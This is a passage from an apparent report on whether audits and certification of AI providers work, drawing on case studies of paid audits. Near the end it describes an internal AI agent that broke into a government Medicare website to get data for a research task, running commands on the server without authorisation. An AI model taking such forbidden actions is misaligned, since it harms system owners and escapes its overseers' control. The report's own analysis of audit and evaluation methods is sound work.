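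*Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare*, by contrast, followed hospitals over time and compared the change after accreditation with the trend elsewhere. It found no significant overall improvement in effectiveness, efficiency or safety, and deaths in hospital may have risen. The researchers considered whether accredited hospitals had started to receive sicker patients, but deaths from heart attacks rose too, and heart attack patients are severely ill at any hospital. They could not explain the increase. The effect of hospital accreditation varies with who inspects, what they look for and what the hospital can afford to change.

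### Security certificates and data breaches

Information security is the field most similar to AI, because it too involves software that changes quickly and failures that companies would prefer not to publicise. ISO/IEC 27001 has been available for two decades, but there is little evidence on whether certified companies suffer fewer breaches. Mirtsch et al. (2021) found little research on how companies manage information security and surveyed 125 organisations that use the standard about their motives, the effects they had noticed and the obstacles they met. Such a survey can show what adopters believe they gained, but not what would have happened without the standard, and managers who have spent a year on a certificate are unlikely to report that it had no benefit. Several other researchers have measured how share prices react when a company announces its certificate, which reflects investors'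 opinions rather than the number of breaches.

Two better-designed studies address the question indirectly. Researchers examined American healthcare providers that attested to "meaningful use", a scheme that encouraged electronic health records and required care with patients' data. They paired these providers with similar ones that had not attested, and compared how each group's breaches changed over time. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any gap that existed between the groups at the start. The effect varied with the kind of breach and with time, so a single figure for "breaches prevented" would be misleading.

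The other study used a survey of Israeli firms about their cyber defences. Firms often buy protection after an attack, so a simple comparison can make protection look useless or even harmful. To correct for this, the researchers used the firms' answers about a cybersecurity directive, which could lead a firm to adopt controls for reasons unrelated to its own history of attacks. With this correction, firms with more security controls were less likely to be breached. This is evidence about controls rather than certificates, but it suggests that certification should reduce breaches if it leads a company to adopt controls it would otherwise have skipped.

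#### Breached companies that were out of compliance

The payment card industry has its own security standard for companies that handle card data. Verizon, which investigates card breaches, reported in 2015 that in ten years it had found no breached company that was fully compliant at the time. Many people took this as proof that compliant companies don't get breached.

Verizon's figure does not establish this, because it is the share of breached companies that were out of compliance. A company deciding whether to invest in compliance needs to know how often compliant and non-compliant companies are breached. To work that out, someone would have to examine companies that had not been breached as thoroughly as those that had.

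Full compliance may be rare among all companies on any given day. Suppose, to invent a figure, that only 3% of companies would pass a forensic examination of every requirement, and that compliance makes no difference to the risk. The chance of finding no compliant company among 20 breached ones is then

*0.97²⁰ ≈ 54%.*

Several hundred breaches without a compliant victim would be much harder to attribute to chance. But after a breach, investigators trace the intruder's path to an old password or a missing update, which will usually break one of the standard's rules. An unbreached company with the same old password may have passed its yearly assessment. If a standard forbids almost every weakness, almost every victim will be noncompliant, whether or not trying to comply helps prevent breaches.

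The title of PECB's *No ISO 27001 certified companies among largest data breaches 2014-2015* could mislead readers in a similar way, by suggesting that certification prevents breaches. PECB, which sells training and certification, cites about 24,000 certified companies worldwide by 2014. If a million organisations held enough data to suffer a very large breach (again an invented figure), 2.4% of them would have been certified. A list of the 20 largest breaches would then have a more than 60% chance of including no certified company, even if certification had no effect on breaches. A headline such as "no certified provider among the year's worst AI incidents" would need the same calculation, especially while few providers are certified.

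### A privacy seal that marked worse websites

In the late 1990s, websites began to display seals from TRUSTe, a company that certified their privacy practices. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) tested whether the seal indicated a trustworthy site, using data from the firm SiteAdvisor on about half a million of the most visited websites. SiteAdvisor's software visited websites, signed up with a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the programs they offered to check for spyware. Edelman also examined a rival privacy seal from BBBOnLine, part of the Better Business Bureau network.

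| Websites | Untrustworthy | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 50 | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 13,148 | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 3 | 287 | 1.0% |

A site with the TRUSTe seal was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as a site without it. The seal was held by 0.17% of trustworthy sites and 0.38% of untrustworthy ones, so by the odds formula for certified providers given earlier, a visitor who saw it should have more than halved the odds that the site was safe. The result held when Edelman allowed for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail the tests. He reported it again in *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results* (2011), and added that search engine advertisements tended to lead to less safe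 sites than ordinary results.

#### Why a lenient seal attracts bad applicants

A seal is worth most to a company that visitors would otherwise distrust. A well-known company gains little from one, but a site that plans to send its users hundreds of emails a week may gain a lot. Such a site fails or doesn't apply when the rules are strict, but when they are lenient it passes, and it has a stronger reason to apply than an honest competitor. TRUSTe relied largely on what applicants said about themselves and had no rule against sending large amounts of email.

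Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* explains why visitors might not learn over time to ignore the seal. They have seen it on dozens of legitimate sites, so they might still trust it when a dubious site displays it. TRUSTe's history fits this account. Reputable companies founded it, and none of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy by Edelman's measure. By January 2006, 1,554 sites were certified, and 3.4% of them were untrustworthy. Edelman had to judge the earlier sites by their behaviour years later, so the trend is less certain than the main result.

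BBBOnLine, TRUSTe's rival, was stricter. It required applicants to belong to a local bureau and have a satisfactory complaints record, and it examined them in more detail. Its better score rests on only three bad sites and is not statistically significant. Among the more complex sites, Edelman's estimate for BBBOnLine was negative, though also not significant. The stricter process also led to a backlog of applicants. BBBOnLine issued only 631 privacy seals and eventually closed the programme to newcomers.

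#### TRUSTe's reply

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings when an earlier version appeared. It said that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. It also objected that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and erred towards calling sites untrustworthy.

The objection about the measure is partly fair, because TRUSTe certified privacy practices, and a site can follow its privacy policy fully while installing irritating software. Edelman answers that visitors took the seal as a sign of a decent business and cared little about the small print. He also disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. Errors in SiteAdvisor's ratings would explain the result only if they affected sites with the seal more than other sites.

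If TRUSTe was right that every applicant had to improve, both sides could be correct. Certification could have made each site somewhat better, even if certified sites were still worse as a group than the rest of the web. A regulator would care about the improvement, while a visitor choosing where to type in an email address would care about how certified sites compared with others.

### What carries over to AI providers

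The difference between thorough and superficial adopters is the finding most likely to hold for AI, because it concerns how people in organisations respond to an outside demand. Working with language models does not make staff less inclined to fill in a form just to have it completed. Potoski and Prakash's explanation for rule-breaking out of ignorance should also apply to AI. AvISO's discovery of unlisted AI tools is a small example.

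An accredited ISO/IEC 42001 audit should be harder for a bad company to pass than TRUSTe's review was, because it does not rely on the applicant's answers alone. But the early holders include Anthropic, AWS and Google, and their reputations give the certificate a good name that later applicants can benefit from. Little-known companies whose products buyers have reason to doubt will have the most to gain. Whether the certificate attracts the careful or the careless among them, and so whether TRUSTe's experience applies to AI certification, depends on how often certifiers reject careless applicants. There is no public record of how often they do.

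The size of these effects should not carry over to AI. The reduction of twenty-five days out of compliance was measured in American factories under American inspectors. AI products also change far faster. A factory may run the same boilers for decades, so what researchers learn about its management in one year is still relevant several years later. Potoski and Prakash published their study more than eight years after ISO 14001 appeared. With a similar delay, the first comparable study of ISO/IEC 42001 would appear in 2032, when the models it examined would be long out of use.

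#### Counting the harm

Hospitals record deaths, and regulators record which factories break the rules. AI has no comparable record of harm that covers both certified and uncertified providers. If certification makes companies better at noticing failures, certified companies will report more of them, and a study based on providers' own incident logs could wrongly conclude that certification makes providers less safe. For example, the refund company records the errors it finds in its monthly checks, while a competitor that never checks records none.

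Researchers could avoid this problem for common errors by testing the products themselves. They could put the same refund questions to the assistants of 50 companies that are about to seek certification and 50 that are not, then repeat the test a year later. They could estimate the effect of certification from how much more the certified companies improved than the others. This would be better evidence than anyone has now, although a company that seeks a certificate may have decided to improve anyway.

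Rare harms are much harder. Suppose one provider in 100 has a serious incident each year and certification halves that to one in 200. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a study with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would have to follow about

*7.85 × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995) ÷ 0.005² ≈ 4,700 providers*

in each group for a year. If the harm were ten times rarer, it would need about 47,000 in each. The Medicare studies could detect differences of a fraction of a percentage point because they had millions of admissions. Only a handful of companies develop the most powerful models, so no comparison of certified and uncertified developers could show whether certification prevents a catastrophe.

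Researchers would have to study more frequent events that precede such a harm, such as a release without its required tests or a safeguard being switched off. A management system is supposed to prevent these events, so an effect should appear there first. Few are visible from outside, so a study would need providers, including uncertified ones, to open their records to someone other than a certifier they pay.

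## How paid audits fail and what has been tried against it

An AI provider that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate chooses its certifier, pays the certifier's fees and can hire a different one later. The shoppers, patients and corporate buyers who rely on the certificate have no say in this. At least in the short run, a certifier makes more money from a client it satisfies than from one it refuses to certify.

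When a company pays for its own audit, the payment can affect the result even if nobody takes a bribe. A certifier can win business by sending auditors who don't press for records, or by grading a serious gap as minor. Companies with something to hide look for such certifiers, a practice known as auditor shopping, and a stricter firm may lose their business without learning why.

### What a certifier stands to lose

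Certifiers answer that leniency is bad for business, because a certifier that passes careless companies risks its accreditation and reputation. They also point out that someone outside the audit team has to approve each certificate. Whether the risks outweigh the fee can partly be calculated.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a certifier makes a profit of £10,000 a year from a client and expects to keep it for six years. If it refuses the certificate, there is a 50% chance that the client leaves. Refusal then costs it, on average,

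*0.5 × 6 × £10,000 = £30,000.*

Suppose also that losing its accreditation would cost the certifier £5 million in future profits. On money alone, it should refuse if the chance that passing this client leads to that loss is above

*£30,000 ÷ £5,000,000 = 0.6%.*

A small certifier with only £500,000 at stake would be deterred only if it saw at least a 6% chance of losing that money. The certifiers' answer is therefore most convincing for large firms, and where accreditation bodies often catch bad decisions. It also leaves out the incentives of individual staff. The manager who would lose the client this year may have left before anyone withdraws the accreditation, and the colleague who approves the certificate is paid from the same fees.

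Credit ratings offer some evidence that the fee matters. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by investors and the other by the companies themselves. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

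### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues then tested what happens when the audited company no longer chooses or pays its auditor. They ran the test in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where the High Court introduced independent pollution audits in 1996.

Under the usual arrangement, a plant hired an audit firm to visit for about a day in each of three seasons. The auditors measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and boiler smoke and reported to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certification for a false report.

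The regulator, the auditors and the plants nevertheless all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For the audit years 2009 and 2010, the researchers put a random half of them under a new system with four parts:

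- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

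Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some of the plants under the usual system. The researchers could then compare the ordinary auditors' reports with the pollution actually coming from the plants' pipes and chimneys.

#### False reports

For suspended particles, an air pollutant, ordinary auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% over it. The auditors put 73% of plants just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while the colleges found only 19% in that range. An auditor who invents a reading apparently chooses one that passes without looking too good.

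Across all pollutants, 29% of ordinary auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new system put 39% of their particle readings in the band just under the limit, while the colleges found 14% there.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 15 of them in the second year. They reported more violations at the plants where the fund paid them than at the plants that paid them directly. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. This suggests that training and qualifications alone may not keep AI auditors honest.

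#### Pollution

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at plants in both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the researchers' own network, J-PAL, gives the reduction as 28%.

Nearly all of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, and it was mostly in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also increase the estimated reduction, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the analysis caps the most extreme readings.

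Duflo and colleagues attribute the pattern to the regulator's penalties. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's power more than 70% of the time. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. Honest reports changed plants' behavior where the plants had reason to fear penalties. A report on an AI provider normally goes to the provider itself, and no authority is set up to act on it.

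#### Which part worked?

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that each change depends on the others. If nobody checked their work, auditors would take the higher pay without auditing any better. If rechecks were the only change, plants would still choose their own auditors and favor those known to be lenient. Random assignment would not be enough if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring.

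The accuracy bonus probably had a separate effect, because reported pollution jumped when it began. But all the auditors under the new system became eligible for it at the same time, so this is weaker evidence than the main comparison. Under the usual system, auditors with a reputation for accuracy seem to have charged higher prices, but this financial reward was clearly too small to keep auditors honest across the market.

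Duflo and colleagues estimate the cost of the new system at $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive. Their measurements cover only two years, and they warn that the people doing the rechecks might in time start colluding with the auditors.

The regulator adopted the ideas. Its leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks by academic auditors in 2012 and put them into force in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funded the research. J-PAL reports that software now assigns the auditors, so that neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits a plant. India's environment ministry issued national rules in August 2025 that also assign auditors at random, under an agency that registers, trains and oversees them, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules,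 2025* (2025). Law and Other Things' legal commentary *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in authority and transparency could still undermine the auditors' credibility.

### What supply-chain auditors report

Clothing brands and other large buyers often require audits of working conditions in the factories that supply them. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 such audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when the individual auditor had been to the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men.

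Selection may explain part of this pattern, because the factories that paid were not chosen at random. But the finding on payment agrees with the one from Gujarat, even though it comes from a different industry and covers many countries.

The other findings matter for ISO/IEC 42001 because a provider often sees the same auditor several times in a three-year cycle. An auditor who returns to the refund company already knows how the assistant works, which saves a day of explanations, but may have stopped asking about things that seemed fine last year. A certifier could keep one auditor for continuity and replace the other at each visit.

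### Delve: conclusions allegedly written in advance

Delve, a San Francisco start-up founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates. On 19 March 2026 an anonymous writer who works for one of its customers published an investigation, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026). It alleged that the company's software came filled with false evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place, and that Delve drafted the auditors' tests and conclusions, which audit firms then signed.

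The allegations draw on a leaked spreadsheet that linked to hundreds of clients' audit reports. According to *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), a summary by the cybersecurity research firm IANS, nearly identical wording appeared in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports, including the same grammatical mistakes, and the auditor's conclusions were identical in all 259 Type 2 reports, including a sentence with a missing word.

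Accountants write these opinions to a standard form, so identical wording does not prove fraud. The missing word suggests that the reports came from one template, but not that nobody tested the controls. A more serious allegation is that some conclusions existed before the observation period ended, when nobody could know whether the controls would work throughout.

Delve denies the allegations. "We have never signed an audit report," it wrote in early April, according to a news report that Infinity Compliance reposted. It said independent auditors review the evidence and reach their own opinions, and it blamed the claims on a targeted cyberattack and misrepresented internal data. It describes the allegedly false evidence as templates. Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, parted ways with the company and removed it from its directory. No known ruling by a court, regulator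 or accreditation body has settled the dispute.

#### The auditors' position

DeepDelver reports that more than 99% of Delve's clients in the previous six months had used one of two audit firms, and calls such firms "certification mills". Delve replied that customers can bring their own auditor or pick one from its network of "independent, accredited" firms, according to AIChief's *delve under fire for fake compliance customer deception*.

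A buyer can't rely much on the word "accredited" here. Accountants sign SOC 2 reports under a professional licence, without the involvement of national accreditation bodies. For ISO/IEC 27001, a buyer would have to check whether each certifying firm is accredited.

Even if every allegation is false, referrals from a software company create a weakness that the usual arrangement lacks, because the audit firm depends on the software company more than on any single client. If the firm receives 200 clients that way, each worth £10,000 a year, a quarrel with the software company over one bad client could cost it £2 million a year. Companies preparing for ISO/IEC 42001 can buy similar software, so they and their customers have reason to ask who introduced the auditor.

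As in Gujarat, the price deserves attention. DeepDelver says that Delve's offer for SOC 2 fell from $15,000 to $6,000 during the sales talks, with ISO/IEC 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test included. If those terms were as described, and the audits and software cost nothing at all, the testers would have earned

*$6,000 ÷ 200 = $30 an hour.*

IANS advises Delve's customers to get written confirmation that the auditors designed and carried out their own tests. It suggests that other companies ask whether an audit firm has a business relationship with their software supplier, and how many clients the firm audits in a year.

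### TRUSTe: rechecks that did not happen

TRUSTe, the company whose privacy seal Edelman found on a disproportionate number of untrustworthy websites, told the public that it rechecked every certified company each year. In November 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, charged that TRUSTe had skipped this recheck in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and January 2013. The FTC also objected that TRUSTe had let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008.

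TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and not to misrepresent its process again. Because it settled, no court tested the charges. The company said it had missed fewer than 10% of the reviews due.

A certifier can easily save money by skipping rechecks, because its clients won't complain. They keep their seals and avoid some work, and visitors to their websites see the same logo as before. For ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, accreditation should make skipping rechecks harder, since assessors can see from a client's file whether a surveillance audit took place, though it is much harder for them to tell from the file whether the auditors looked properly.

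The FTC's case against TRUSTe was based on what the company had said about its own work. The same approach could work against an American certifier of AI providers that advertised yearly audits and didn't carry them out. It would be of little use against a certifier that promised to check only a small sample and did so.

### PIP: a sound system and the wrong silicone

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made breast implants. European law required an outside body to approve its quality system before it could sell them. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier, which approved the system from 1997. In March 2010, French inspectors found that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use. As many as 400,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants.

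TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It did not examine the company's business records or have any implants tested. PIP's founder, whom a French court later convicted of fraud, admitted ordering staff to hide the evidence before inspections. The auditors saw a documented quality system for implants made with approved silicone, while the factory was using unapproved silicone.

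Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. The case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in February 2017 that a certifier like TÜV Rheinland has no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if it has evidence that a device may not meet the requirements, it must take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court held that national law determines when a certifier has to compensate patients.

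Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later that year. In 2018, however, France's highest civil court overturned a judgment that had cleared TÜV Rheinland, and in May 2021, eleven years after the discovery, the Paris Court of Appeal found the certifier negligent and liable to some of the women. A patient's chance of compensation therefore depended partly on where she sued.

The payment may have had little to do with this failure. An auditor assigned and paid by a regulator might also have missed the silicone if it had announced its visits and looked only at the quality system. The purchase records were more useful than the procedures because they came partly from suppliers, who had no reason to help the manufacturer lie. Auditors of AI companies have similar sources, such as bills for the computing a company says it used on safety tests, or complaints that went to the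 retailer and never reached the developer.

### Who could choose and pay an AI certifier

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper on audits of companies that build the most capable AI models, warns of "rubber stamping" when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they assess. Insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers in high-stakes fields or a levy on the whole industry could pay instead. The paper gives particular attention to insurers and regulators, but it does not yet recommend any of these arrangements because there is so little evidence on how they work.

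An insurer has reason to want accurate audits, because it pays when it underestimates a risk. (The paper's contributors include staff of the AI Underwriting Company, who have a commercial interest in the idea.) But an insurer cares about harm that leads to claims, and hardly any shoppers would sue over a £40 refund. It might consider the refund assistant very low-risk even before the company added its controls.

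A pooled fee would be fairly easy to calculate for ISO/IEC 42001, because the audit rules already set a minimum time. At an invented rate of £1,200 a day, the refund company would pay

*8.5 × £1,200 = £10,200*

into a fund for its first audit. The fund would draw a certifier at random from those with the right accreditation and pay it the same amount whatever the result. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's business, so one draw could last for the three-year cycle.

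Random assignment is harder to impose on AI providers because certification is voluntary. Gujarat could force a plant to accept its auditor, but an AI provider that dislikes its assigned certifier can buy an unaccredited certificate or go without. Random assignment would probably require the backing of a law or a large customer. A company such as Microsoft, which already requires the certificate from some AI suppliers, could choose and pay the certifier itself. The supply-chain research suggests that auditors would then report more problems. But a supplier with 50 customers could not handle 50 separate audits, so the customers would have to share one.

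Making companies change certifiers every few years, which seems like a milder version of the same remedy, still lets them look for another lenient one. Gujarat's old rules limited plants to three years in a row with the same auditor, and the audits were still full of false readings.

Assessors would still face some pressure if developers didn't pay them. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers choose whether to let outsiders assess their models. An assessor may soften a finding to keep its access to the next model, even if a charity pays for the work. They recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that standard terms of engagement stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditing and the industry. Disclosure is the easiest of these to adopt. Many readers of SOC 2 reports would have found it useful if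 the certificate had named whoever referred the client.

### Surprise visits and second opinions

Europe changed its rules after PIP. Since May 2021, its medical device regulation has required certifiers to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test a sample of products. Accredited certifiers of AI providers can make surprise visits, but they are not required to do so routinely.

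A surprise visit to an AI company's office would often reveal little, because the evidence is on servers. A surprise request for records might work better. The certifier could ask the refund company for the full event logs from three dates by the end of the day, too soon for anyone to alter them. Requests at random times throughout the year would be more useful than one visit because, as the American hospital inspections showed, people may behave better only while inspectors are there.

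The rechecks in Gujarat had a different target, the auditor. Besides watching some audits in person, accreditation bodies could send a second team to a random sample of clients a few weeks after the first audit, to read the same files and interview the same people. Suppose a certifier wrongly passes five companies a year, and a second team would always notice. The chance that all five escape is

*0.9⁵ ≈ 59% if the accreditation body rechecks 10% of clients, and*

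*0.8⁵ ≈ 33% if it rechecks 20%.*

At the 20% rate, the chance of escaping for three years in a row is below 4%. The chance of being caught would therefore easily exceed the 0.6% at which refusing a bad client became the better choice, provided the certifier really would lose its accreditation.

However, two honest teams can disagree about a management system more easily than about a pipe. One auditor may grade a nonconformity as minor while another grades it as major. A single disagreement should therefore count for little, and accreditation bodies would have to look for certifiers whose results are consistently milder than the second team's. Rechecks also cost money, and companies would complain about being audited twice. Still, accreditation bodies could try rechecks without waiting for a new law, and they would learn how much two audits of the same AI provider usually differ.

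### Publishing what auditors find

If certifiers published their findings, buyers could tell a company that passed easily from one that barely passed. But publication would also give clients more to lose from a bad report, and so more reason to pressure their auditors. In Gujarat, where a bad report could get a plant closed, auditors responded by fabricating favorable reports. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar risk for AI, where bad publicity over safety incidents may lead companies to hide the incidents and assessors to soften their conclusions.

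Publishing results by certifier would reduce reliance on any one audit. Each certifier could report how many companies applied, how many gave up or failed, how many major nonconformities its auditors recorded and how many certificates it withdrew. A certifier that had never failed an AI provider in 300 audits would then need to explain why. The suspicious bunching of readings just under Gujarat's limit became obvious only when someone looked at hundreds of reports together, and the repeated sentences in the Delve reports were discovered only because of a leak.

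An accreditation body could use such figures to decide where to send its second teams. They wouldn't prove that a certifier is lenient, because a strict one may attract only well-prepared clients and then fail hardly any of them.

### Making certifiers pay for harm

Liability gives a certifier a reason to be careful even when its accreditation body notices nothing. In the earlier example, refusing a bad client cost the certifier £30,000. A 1% chance of paying £3 million in damages for certifying that client would be an equal expected loss. Liability also matters when the company that caused the harm has collapsed, as PIP had, and the certifier is the only one left with money.

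Someone harmed by the lax provider's medical chatbot would find it hard to win a case against the auditors. She would have to show that they were careless by the standards of their job, that a careful audit would have exposed the fault, and that exposing it would have prevented her injury. The European court's ruling in the PIP case applied to medical devices and does not bind courts dealing with ISO/IEC 42001, but a certifier could use its reasoning to argue that nobody required the certifier to test the product.

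Heavier liability might also make audits worse in some ways. Certifiers could narrow the scope of their certificates, add disclaimers or turn away medical companies. Courts might do better to concentrate on warnings that a certifier ignored, as the European court did. If an auditor saw 1,200 dangerous answers a month in the company's own figures and wrote nothing down, the case is much simpler than one about a fault nobody noticed.

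### An auditor for the auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body to oversee auditors of the most capable AI systems. The government would approve its standards, and it could hold auditors accountable, for example by revoking their accreditation. Their model is the board that the United States created to oversee financial auditors in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the Enron scandal. That board decides who may audit public companies, investigates bad audits and sets fines. Companies still pick and pay their auditors, and Congress did not adopt the mandatory rotation that three former chairmen of the US financial regulator had supported.

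Accreditation bodies already provide some oversight of ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers, but the certifiers pay them too. In the United States a certifier can choose between several accreditation bodies, including ANAB and IAS, so these bodies may face the same conflict of interest as the certifiers. The conflict is probably milder for them, because losing one certifier's fees matters less to an accreditation body than losing a big client does to a small certifier. Withdrawing a certifier's accreditation can also hurt hundreds of innocent clients, so an accreditation body is unlikely to do it over one careless audit, and a fine would be easier to use.

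An oversight body funded publicly or by a flat levy could fine certifiers, order second audits and publish the results without asking anyone it oversees for money. It would need staff who understand AI, and would have to compete with certifiers and AI companies to hire them.

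## Checks that reach AI models and products

Better incentives could lead certifiers to report their findings more honestly, but certifiers would still be auditing a management system, not the model or the product that customers use. Other kinds of checks examine models and products, but they have their own weaknesses.

### The organisation, the model and the product

Mökander, Schuett, Kirk and Floridi (2023) divide audits of large language models into three layers. A governance audit examines the company that develops the model, a model audit examines the model before release, and an application audit examines a product built on it. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 belongs to the governance layer.

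The refund assistant shows why the layers need separate checks. A governance audit of the refund company would find that it has set a 0.2% ceiling on wrong answers and checks monthly. A model audit might find that the language model tends to agree with users who insist they are right. An application audit might find that the assistant therefore promises refunds to insistent shoppers at one shoe retailer.

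| Object | What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate contributes | What remains unexamined |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation | Evidence that people had assigned responsibilities, assessed risks and followed up failures | Activities outside the scope, which may include the developer's internal uses of AI, and anything since the last visit |
| The model | Evidence that the developer set test criteria and kept the results | How the model behaves, including abilities nobody tested for and versions released later |
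| The product | Evidence that the company manages the product's risks, if the product is in scope | How often the product fails with a particular buyer's data, tools and customers |

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion about a whole company drawn from a sound check of one part. They describe four ways this happens. Auditors may examine the safest system while a riskier one runs elsewhere. A company may change a filter, an instruction or a tool after the audit, so that the same model behaves differently. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat carries out a harmful task in small steps as an agent. And a company may protect its public product well but leave the model itself easy to steal, so that a thief can run it without the product's safeguards.

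### OpenAI's SOC 2 report and the Medicare breach

OpenAI's latest SOC 2 Type 2 report covers 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026, a period that includes a 2026 incident at the company. According to OpenAI, the report covered controls relevant to security, availability, confidentiality and privacy. Customers can look up the products in scope in OpenAI's compliance table. The July 2026 version lists business products but no training runs or internal test models.

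On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare statistics website. Its task was to find how much the government spends per person on skin medicines in Victoria (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*). A timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents tabled in parliament, shows that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to the Medicare site, where it found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file.

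Stanciuc writes that the agent stole login credentials, but OpenAI, in an email to Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials or personal information. Both accounts say the agent was an internal model without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI writes that its models accessed Australian government sites "during internal training and evaluation".

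#### Why the breach does not show that the report was wrong

The accountant's opinion covered controls over certain products, which did not include the agent. Those controls also had a different purpose, since customers read a SOC 2 report mainly to learn whether a supplier protects the data they entrust to it. In June, OpenAI's own software intruded on a government agency whose data OpenAI was never supposed to hold.

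Some controls, such as a rule on which outside addresses a server can contact, may serve both customer products and training. If the report covered a rule like that and the rule had failed for months, the accountant may have missed something. The breach alone does not show whether this happened, and the public cannot check because OpenAI gives the report only to customers who log in.

#### Why the report could not have ruled it out

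OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, about six weeks after the report's period ended. The team found it by reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", a search it began after OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. If an accountant had asked OpenAI's staff about such incidents on 30 June, the staff would have answered honestly but incorrectly, because they had not yet discovered the breach.

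Sampling would hardly have helped. Suppose there had been one billion runs and ten of them had broken into something. An accountant who drew a million runs at random, far more than any audit team could read, would have found at least one of the ten with a probability of only

*1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1%.*

A check of the model's behaviour could have caught the problem in advance. For example, an evaluator could have given the internal model a research task, put the necessary figures behind a login on a test server, and watched what the model did.

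### Tests of a model by outsiders

Outside evaluators of an AI model generally choose an ability or tendency that worries them, such as breaking into computers or deceiving users. They write tasks that would reveal it, give the model the tools it would need, and count how often it succeeds. They may also spend days trying to provoke bad behaviour by hand, which is called red-teaming.

When Brundage and colleagues reviewed the field in December 2025, most evaluators could only send questions and read answers, as an ordinary user can. A few saw a model before its release or could read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Most assessments covered the model but not how the company made decisions about it, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 audit mainly examines how the company makes those decisions.

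A careful evaluator states the effort and access behind a finding and limits the conclusion to match. In an example from Brundage and colleagues, evaluators report that they worked for three weeks through the programming interface and found no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. That conclusion applies only to the version they tested, with its settings at the time, and Brundage and colleagues warn that changes can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate lasts three years, but it covers how a company assigns and reviews work, which usually changes more slowly.

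### Tests of a product

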